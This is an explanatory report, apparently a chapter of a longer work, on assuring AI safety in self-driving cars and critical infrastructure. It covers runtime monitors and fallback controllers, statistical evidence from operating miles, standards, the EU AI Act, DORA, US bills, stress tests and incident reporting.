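A company can keep testing its safety claims after release by tracking what engineers call safety performance indicators. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a car that must never hit a pedestrian and should normally stay at least a metre away. If one car often breaks the one-metre rule, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, part of the design or the safety case is probably wrong, and the company can find this out before anyone is hurt.

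A detailed safety case can still be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses claiming accidents are unlikely enough to authorise operation "are so often wrong", and does not attribute this to wickedness. If the company lets outsiders read it, a written case at least helps them find the mistake.

### What engineers cannot know about a trained network

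Airliners have a very good safety record, although nobody has tested their software for 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this to how well aviation engineers understand the software. The engineers state exactly what it must do, check that the code does it, and check that any extra code is harmless. If this work makes them 95% sure that the software has no faults, then after *n* hours without failure they can expect about 10*n* more, whereas an observer who knew nothing about the software could expect only about *n*.

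So if a few new aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin with. The first year's experience then supports a claim about the second, when more aircraft are flying. Philip Koopman, the specialist who blamed Waymo's management for the jams in San Francisco, objects that early passengers face a greater risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree about the risk, but consider the approach ethical because they think even the early risk is low enough to tolerate.

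They argue that machine learning rules out the first step. Training sets millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network, and engineers cannot explain in enough detail how those numbers produce the right behaviour. A network that works on its training examples should also work on similar ones, but no strong method can guarantee it. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to see can completely change what a network recognises. Without understanding how the network works, engineers have little besides testing, which cannot support claims about very rare failures.

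### Guards and simpler controllers

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose to trust the AI as little as possible and put simpler, well-understood parts around it. One such part is a runtime monitor, a program that checks the AI while it works:

1. The AI proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the result and compares it with a safety limit.
3. If the result is within the limit, the action goes ahead.
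4. If not, the monitor blocks the action and hands control to a simpler controller.

Their example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system tracks its position, and an ordinary guidance system turns it back if it gets too close to the edge. Neither uses AI, so engineers can verify both in the traditional way, and the drone stays inside even if its AI flies badly. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is similar, since recognising a command to delete a database doesn't require AI.

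The handover must happen while the simpler controller can still prevent harm. For a car travelling at speed *v*, with a delay of *t* seconds and braking of *a*, the stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 30 miles an hour, with a half-second delay and firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, a vehicle needs about 22 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore brake when an obstacle is 22 metres ahead. A larger margin allows for worse tyres but causes more unnecessary stops.

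Engineers can easily verify this formula, but the car needs the obstacle's position to apply it. Navigation equipment can locate the edge of a block of airspace but not a child behind a parked van. Recognising people and vehicles in a busy street generally requires machine learning. If the monitor relies on the same perception software as the main system, neither will react to a pedestrian that the software misses.

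Uber's fatal crash in 2018 involved a problem of this kind, in addition to the disabled emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby list how the car's software classified the victim, a woman walking with a bicycle. Over about four and a half seconds, the classification switched repeatedly between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so the software never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfectly verified braking rule is of little use if the software gives it the wrong path.

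A simple emergency brake could work without AI, but it would be crude. The American Automobile Association found that the automatic brakes now sold in cars helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side-on collisions at junctions. A brake that reacts to any object may also stop the car suddenly for an empty cardboard box.

The company could add a second perception system with different sensors and training data. As with the banks' credit models, this helps only if the two make different mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini explained that even separately built programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose one scene in 100 is hard, and each system misses one pedestrian in 100 in hard scenes and none in easy ones. Each then misses one pedestrian in 10,000 overall, and both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million, which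 is 100 times as often as if their mistakes were independent. Proving by testing that the joint rate is lower would again take too long.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose using several layers, as nuclear plants do. One system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the others fail. In a car, the main AI might recognise a cardboard box and decide to drive over it. A second, more cautious AI would detect only an unknown object and change lanes. A simple brake without AI would act if both had failed. The strongest evidence would concern this brake, and the cautious AI would make most of the brake's sudden stops unnecessary.

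This approach works well for the drone, because a verified system can measure the danger directly. For city driving it is still mostly research, since nobody has built a brake that handles every hazard without too many false alarms. Sometimes it is better to change the task. For example, a driverless shuttle on its own fenced track does not have to recognise pedestrians.

### The case for evidence from the road

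Other researchers think operating experience deserves more weight because machine learning rules out many other kinds of evidence. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue that Kalra and Paddock's method ignores everything a company knows about its car before the first mile. One of them later pointed out in a post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that "nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions".

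Zhao and colleagues include this knowledge without asking for more than an assessor can justify. The assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the car meets its design goal, a death rate of *ε* per mile or less. The method then assumes the least favourable situation that fits this belief. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p* is at least

*θ*e^(−*εn*) / (*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*))

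The numerator represents a car that just meets its design goal, and the last term represents a car whose death rate is slightly above *p*. As the car drives further without a death, the last term shrinks much faster than the numerator. In the table, *p* is the death rate for human drivers, and the design goal is a hundredth of that rate.

| Confidence before driving | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
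|---|---|
| 10% | 477 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor who starts at 50% needs almost exactly as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated, while one who starts at 90% needs about four months of driving at Waymo's recent rate but has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying partly on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify without machine learning. These are much the same as Bloomfield and Rushby's guards, so the two approaches are closer than they first appear.

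Updates are a problem for both. If a simple safety subsystem largely determines how often the car kills someone, small changes to the AI may not matter much, so Zhao and colleagues accept a constant failure rate as a first approximation. For a major update or a new country, they use what the assessor knows about how the old and new failure rates relate, so that some of the earlier evidence still counts. Littlewood and Strigini are more cautious about repairs, because there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program.

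Waiting for better evidence can also do harm. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compared 500 scenarios and found that introducing driverless cars sooner, so that they could improve sooner, might save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. This is a serious argument for releasing a car that is only somewhat safer than human drivers, but it still requires evidence that the car is safer.

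Much of the disagreement is about how safe the car has to be. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said it would be a disaster if driverless cars caused even 320. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public might demand a car 100 or even 1,000 times safer than a human driver. Showing that a car is 100 times safer would take at least 27.5 billion miles without a death, or about 135 years at Waymo's recent pace. Evidence from the road alone can establish that a car is safer than the average driver, but not that it is as safe as an airliner.

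### Technical standards

Existing standards draw on all of these ideas. Bloomfield and Rushby report that UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators. They also cite F3269, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft that endorses conventional monitors around complex or AI-based functions. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

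Waymo follows the RAVE checklist for evidence gathered after release. The checklist sets out good practices for comparing the crash rates of automated and human drivers, and it is being developed into an international standard. Other work focuses on the AI component. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the engineering society SAE have worked on guidance for machine learning in aircraft.

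### One safe car and a safe fleet

As with the hospitals that share a supplier, a low average failure rate does not rule out many failures at once. A faulty update could cause dozens of crashes in a single morning, and no one could have predicted it from the fleet's record.

The safety case for version 7 has a similar gap. Its fourth claim is that the car stops safely if its main software fails. Many of the cars that waited for help in San Francisco could individually have met that claim. To cover such a jam, the company needs a claim about the whole fleet, perhaps that no more than 20 cars will stand in traffic lanes at once during a citywide power cut. The evidence for this claim might include the number of staff, the expected number of requests and a full rehearsal. One doubt would be whether the phone network would still work.

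Ordinary driving provides very little evidence for this claim, however many miles the fleet covers, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many power cuts the fleet has been through. Three power cuts without a jam show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 63% of power cuts will cause one.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that failures among correctly working parts often surprise engineers because they have defined the system too narrowly. They recommend hazard analysis methods that include the people and organisations around the machine. Other researchers applied one of these methods to an AI system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

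An entire sector is even harder to assess. Two neighbouring hospitals might each name the other as the fallback in their safety cases, and only someone who read both cases could notice that the hospitals have the same AI supplier. Hospitals and companies have little reason to show one another such documents, so probably only a regulator with the legal power to demand them could compare them.

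## Rules and proposals for operators of critical infrastructure

As of December 2026, hardly any law in the United States or Europe requires operators such as hospitals to write safety cases for AI and submit them to a regulator, who would need them to compare one operator with another. The most detailed American advice is voluntary, and the EU has postponed the duties that would matter most to power and water companies. European banks face stricter rules, but these cover technology in general, not AI specifically.

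### Voluntary principles for industrial control systems

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the flow of water through a waterworks. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. The document advises operators to understand AI, check that they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. Following the advice is voluntary.

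CISA says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in critical infrastructure plants. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. It also advises them to decide in advance how badly an AI component must perform before the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control, and to list their AI components and everything that relies on them. Many companies would learn from such a list, for the first time, whether they depend on AI.

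CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode manual skills. It suggests training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. It also wants suppliers to disclose where they host their models, to warn customers of signs that the AI may give bad advice, and to let operators switch AI features off. An operator can ask a supplier for these terms in a contract, but a small water company may have little power to insist on them.

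The document includes a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead with few false alarms. The company hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be much worse, particularly if staff had stopped inspecting the generator. The sepsis alarm was also a plausible model, and it missed many cases.

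### The EU's AI Act and DORA

The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding law. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) explains that the Act treats some AI in critical infrastructure as "high-risk". This category includes safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Most duties fall on the companies that supply the AI. They must document the system, make it robust, monitor it after sale and report incidents. They must also design it so that people can oversee it, where relevant with built-in limits that the system cannot override. Operators must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to competent staff.

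These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, and the EU has since postponed them. Although the Act is in force, a water company does not yet have to meet these duties.

The Act's preamble describes these safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. A fire alarm in a data centre fits that description well, but an AI program that a company needs to run its grid might arguably fall outside the category, even though that kind of dependence is the greater danger.

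Sharma and Pursiainen try to fill in what the law leaves vague by matching the degree of human control to the task. AI can balance a power grid alone within fixed limits, because people can't react within milliseconds. In routine operation, a person supervises and can step in. When engineers restore a failed service, a person approves each important action, and in a crisis, people set the goals and limits. The scheme is sensible, but a company still needs enough people available to fill these roles.

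The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It covers information technology generally, including AI services. Companies must restrict access to their systems, test their continuity plans, report major incidents and keep a register of their technology suppliers for supervisors.

European authorities use these registers to find suppliers that many financial companies rely on. They can then inspect those suppliers directly, demand information and make recommendations. Their first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. DORA thus lets supervisors see when many banks share a supplier, which a single bank could not easily discover.

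Its powers over suppliers are weaker than its powers over banks. A supplier can decline to follow a recommendation, and the supervisors' last resort is to make banks stop using that supplier. That would be slow. Even the Pentagon, which could give orders to its contractors, took seven months to replace Claude.

### American banks and AI agents

Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that US federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance. State attorneys general want Congress to make rules that cover these agents.

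Despite the exclusion, banks must still operate safely when they use agents. The agencies may have a reasonable motive for excluding agents, since advice written for a model that calculates a credit score doesn't suit a program that plans and acts, and guidance on agents could be out of date within months.

Still, banks already have to deal with agents, including ones they did not choose. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds raised the problem in a November letter to the director of national intelligence. Greig and Smalley (2026) report in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* that several US banks have said they cannot tell whether an agent that enters an account is working for the customer or has gone rogue. Each bank can create its own test, but a common way for agents to identify themselves would require coordination. On this point the attorneys general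 seem to have the better case, although the agencies could probably revise guidance faster than Congress could revise a law.

### Bills and review boards

On 18 November, the day after the NSA's network failed, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a proposal in Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would create the board, introduce safeguards for AI agents in federal agencies, and strengthen coordination between CISA and technology providers.

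The United States has a similar board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden set up in 2021. The chair of a U.S. Senate hearing compared it to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane, car and rail accidents. But Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, reports that the Cyber Safety Review Board has been vacant since January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed its members in the middle of an investigation into Chinese hacking.

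After the November outages, the organisations involved mostly investigated themselves. Microsoft wrote its own post-mortem, and the FAA is investigating the air traffic outage with L3Harris, the contractor whose installation may have triggered it. Robert Silvers, a former chair of the board, told Hanson that independent reviews matter because others can learn from them. Such a review would be especially useful for the air traffic outage, because the FAA, L3Harris and HPE each have an interest in a different explanation.

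Several earlier bills from 2026 concentrate on AI companies or on helping operators:

- A House Republican's bill would make developers of advanced AI report serious safety failures and security breaches to the government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).
- Senator Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), aims to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents.
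- Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for AI agents after the Hugging Face break-in, as Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, reported.
- Gottheimer also proposed a $100 million trial in which CISA would give infrastructure operators free access to the most advanced models, according to Starks (2026), in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*.

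A duty that falls only on developers would miss much of the harm described so far. A developer may know that its model stopped working for three hours, but only the hospital using it knows whether patients waited longer as a result.

### Applying the rules to the earlier failures

Four safeguards might have prevented or reduced several of the failures in hospitals and companies and on city streets. The table shows how far the CISA principles and the two European laws provide for each.

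| Safeguard | CISA principles (voluntary) | EU AI Act (duties postponed) | DORA (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on an agent's permissions | Advised | Built-in limits for safety components, where relevant | Required, through general access rules |
| Test of demand from a whole fleet | No | No | Only for a company's own peak load |
| Fallback drill | Training and emergency plans advised | Competent overseers, but no drill | Required for continuity plans, but not for manual skills |
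| Disclosure of shared suppliers | To the customer only | No | To supervisors |

These instruments do not cover most of the failures. Amazon's Cost Explorer and PocketOS's database were not industrial equipment, and neither company was a European bank. The AI Act excludes military uses, so it would not have applied to the strike on Minab even if Europeans had carried it out.

CISA recommends logging an AI system's actions under an identity distinct from any user's. This would have helped slightly at Amazon, where anyone investigating the Cost Explorer outage could have quickly seen which actions Kiro took and which the engineer took. A separate identity also makes it easier to give the agent fewer rights, though logging alone does not restrict what it can do.

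Requiring human oversight would have helped less than it seems, because Waymo and the US military already had human overseers. A better rule would require operators to show that their reviewers can cope, and have enough time and information to refuse, in the worst hour that can reasonably be expected. For Waymo, this would mean stating how many requests its staff can answer in an hour and how many a citywide power cut would produce.

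### Why compliant operators can still fail together

A rule that makes each operator more reliable can still leave all of them exposed to the same failure. Suppose ten payment companies can choose between two AI suppliers. Supplier A fails on one day in 1,000 and supplier B on one day in 800. A regulator tells each company to choose the more reliable supplier, so all ten choose A and pass their inspections.

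When all ten companies use the same supplier, they fail together about once every 2.7 years. If five had chosen supplier B instead, and the suppliers failed independently, all ten would fail on the same day about once in 2,200 years. The average company would have about 12% more failures, and one group of five or the other would be down roughly every 15 months. Society might well accept that trade, since customers could still pay through the other five companies. But no single company has a reason to choose the less reliable supplier, and a rule that requires inspecting companies one at a time would discourage that choice.

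Companies may also prepare too little because they bear the full cost but get only part of the benefit. Suppose a manual backup costs a company $1 million a year, saves it $400,000 in expected losses and saves everyone else $2 million. The backup is worth having, but the company loses $600,000 a year by keeping it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI developers spend too little on the robustness of the whole system because the costs are concentrated and the benefits are widely spread. Its proposed remedies, drawn from nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure, include commitments made in advance, shared procedures and permanent bodies where organisations can coordinate a response.

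ARI (2026), an advocacy group's report, proposes making AI infrastructure a separate critical sector. In the US system, a sector gets a lead agency and formal ways to coordinate. One criterion for designating a sector is that existing frameworks do not adequately manage risks across it, and the payment example suggests why they might not.

Creating a critical infrastructure sector is slow. CyberScoop quotes someone who worked on the attempt to create one for space systems and found that everyone in government had to agree on the lead agency. A CISA programme called ANCHOR-CI offers a quicker route because it lets the agency's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Either change would help officials find the right people in an emergency, but it would not by itself make a hospital keep a backup.

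### The Carnegie Endowment's case for acting now

In *Load-Bearing*, which the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) consider the whole problem of dependence. Kolasky once ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, which studied risks across sectors. In January 2024 the three warned about society's reliance on a few large cloud companies, and they think several large outages since then have confirmed that warning.

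Pendleton and colleagues argue that critical services are adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to manage the risks. AI is becoming essential to energy, transport and communications, while a few private companies receive most of the investment in it. AI also needs electricity, water, data centres and telecommunications, so a failure in AI can bring down these services, and a failure in these services can bring down AI. They expect AI to gradually replace workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in during a failure or reverse the change later.

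The use of AI in critical infrastructure has been compared to utilities' decision in the 1990s to start connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The comparison is apt because each connection was convenient at first, and the problems appeared only after the connections had become hard to remove.

Pendleton and colleagues think the stakes are higher now. They say a failure in a bank's AI might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, while a failure in a utility's control system may cut off power. This comparison understates the harm a bank failure can cause, because people who cannot make payments soon have trouble buying food and fuel.

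Pendleton and colleagues base their recommendations for AI on established practices for introducing advanced technology into critical systems. They address the recommendations to federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental bodies, and think other countries could use them too. They present resilience as a condition for getting AI's benefits, whereas critics of regulation tend to think that pursuing it reduces innovation.

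They believe there is little time to act because changing course will become more expensive. Many operators are still deciding how to use AI, and hundreds of billions of dollars are flowing into it, so the industry can bear the added expense. Later, the models and the services built around them will make repairs difficult and perhaps too expensive. A water company planning a new control room, for example, can keep some manual controls for a small part of the budget. Ten years later, it may have removed the old equipment and lost the staff who knew how to use it.

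Virginia's experience with data centres supports this view. Regulators started writing binding standards only after the centres had become a large part of local demand, and the largest loss of load came before those standards were ready. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is evidence against it, because a determined customer was still able to replace an AI model that had spread through its systems, although few water companies have the Pentagon's money or bargaining power.

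Regulating early is also risky because lawmakers know less about the technology. A detailed rule for today's agents could force companies to keep a design that soon becomes obsolete. This is a reason to start with measures that would be useful however AI develops, such as listing what depends on it and practising how to work without it.

### Stress tests and incident reports

Stress tests and incident reporting could both help a regulator see risks that no single operator can. In a stress test, the regulator gives many organisations the same bad scenario, asks how each would respond and combines the answers. Bank supervisors have long used such tests to check whether banks could survive a recession.

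A test of operators' dependence on AI might assume that the largest model supplier is unavailable for three days, starting on a Monday morning. Suppose 30 of a region's 40 hospitals use that supplier, and each of them plans to send ten emergency patients a day to a neighbour during an outage. An inspector who reads only one of these plans may find it reasonable, but together the 30 hospitals need 300 places a day. If the other ten hospitals can each take eight extra patients a day, there are only 80 places, which leaves 220 patients a day without one.

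The regulator would then have to repeat the calculation, because each response changes the situation for everyone else. In Virginia, the first data centres to disconnect raised the voltage, which made others disconnect. A test that stopped after the first round of answers would have missed that second group.

Stress tests cover only what their designers imagine. Nobody seems to have planned for a power cut causing robotaxis to block an ambulance. Operators may also give optimistic answers about procedures they have never tried, so some tests need to include a real exercise. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that some risks are beyond anyone's imagination and others make sense only after the crisis.

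Incident reporting can reveal these surprises because it starts from what has already happened. It works best when many operators report to the same place. If a fault in an AI model appears once every 50 years of use at one hospital, most hospitals will never see it. If 500 hospitals report, a regulator will see about ten cases a year and may notice that they all involve the same model. Reports therefore have to include the model and its version. Operators should also report near misses, such as the fruitless calls to Waymo's hotline six months before the power cut.

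People will report fewer incidents if they expect punishment. A House subcommittee has proposed an AI incident reporting programme for the Defense Department that includes protected disclosures, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), although many details remain vague. Protected disclosures have had some success in aviation, but they need a clear limit so that a company cannot escape responsibility for negligence just by reporting it.

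Incident reports suit small, recurring faults, such as bad advice from a model. They are a poor guide to disasters that have never happened, and a regulator should not wait for several disasters to collect data. Stress tests are a better method for rare events that would affect everyone at once, and incident reports can help make the test scenarios more realistic. With either method, someone needs the power to act on the results. NERC's recommendations after the first Virginia event were only voluntary.

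### The case against new rules

The cost of complying with new rules can fall very unevenly on operators. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, the report of a 2024 workshop, notes differences in resources between operators. If compliance costs $500,000 a year, a utility with five million customers pays ten cents per customer, while one with 10,000 customers pays $50. The smaller utility might cut maintenance to cover the cost, which could do more harm than the AI would have done. Gottheimer's $100 million trial avoids this problem by offering operators help instead of imposing a new duty, but operators who ignore the risk can also decline the help.

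RAND partly answers the objection about cost by arguing that the ability to manage AI risks may become a competitive advantage for companies and countries if damaging incidents become more common. A company that recovers in an hour may well win customers from one that takes a week. But this works only where customers can switch providers, which few people can do with their water company.

Another objection is that rules may delay safer technology. Waymo's cars have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so a year's delay would probably lead to more deaths. Rules can also slow improvements to systems already in use. Many hospitals were slow to replace Epic's original sepsis model, and requiring new approval for every update might have kept even more of them on the old version. A strict deadline for installing security patches could cause some of the outages that lawmakers want to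 prevent. Cantwell and Rounds note in their letter that testing and installing fixes across connected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services.

These are good arguments against slow approval and rigid deadlines. They are weaker against a rule that operators must be able to work without their AI for a day, since that rule does not stop anyone from adopting a better model. It might speed up adoption, because a hospital with a working fallback can try a new model with less risk.

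Opponents also say that existing regulators already cover most of this area. The FDA clears medical devices, California regulates robotaxis, and FERC oversees the standards for the grid. At a House hearing in early December, Democrats signalled that they wanted new security rules for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the White House opposes regulating AI, although seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans.

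Overlapping regulation can make infrastructure more fragile. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that it slows construction and encourages concentration, which creates single points of failure. If only the largest companies can afford the lawyers needed to comply, more services will depend on those companies. The report still supports basic security requirements and a new critical sector for AI.

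The objection is strongest where one regulator already understands the equipment. An AI agency would probably know less about grid voltage than NERC does, and CISA tells operators to fit AI into their existing safety procedures. The objection is weaker when a failure spreads between services that answer to different officials, as in San Francisco, where a fault at an electricity company stopped robotaxis, which then delayed an ambulance. Existing regulators could share supplier registers and run joint stress tests without a new agency, but they would need legal authority to exchange confidential company information.
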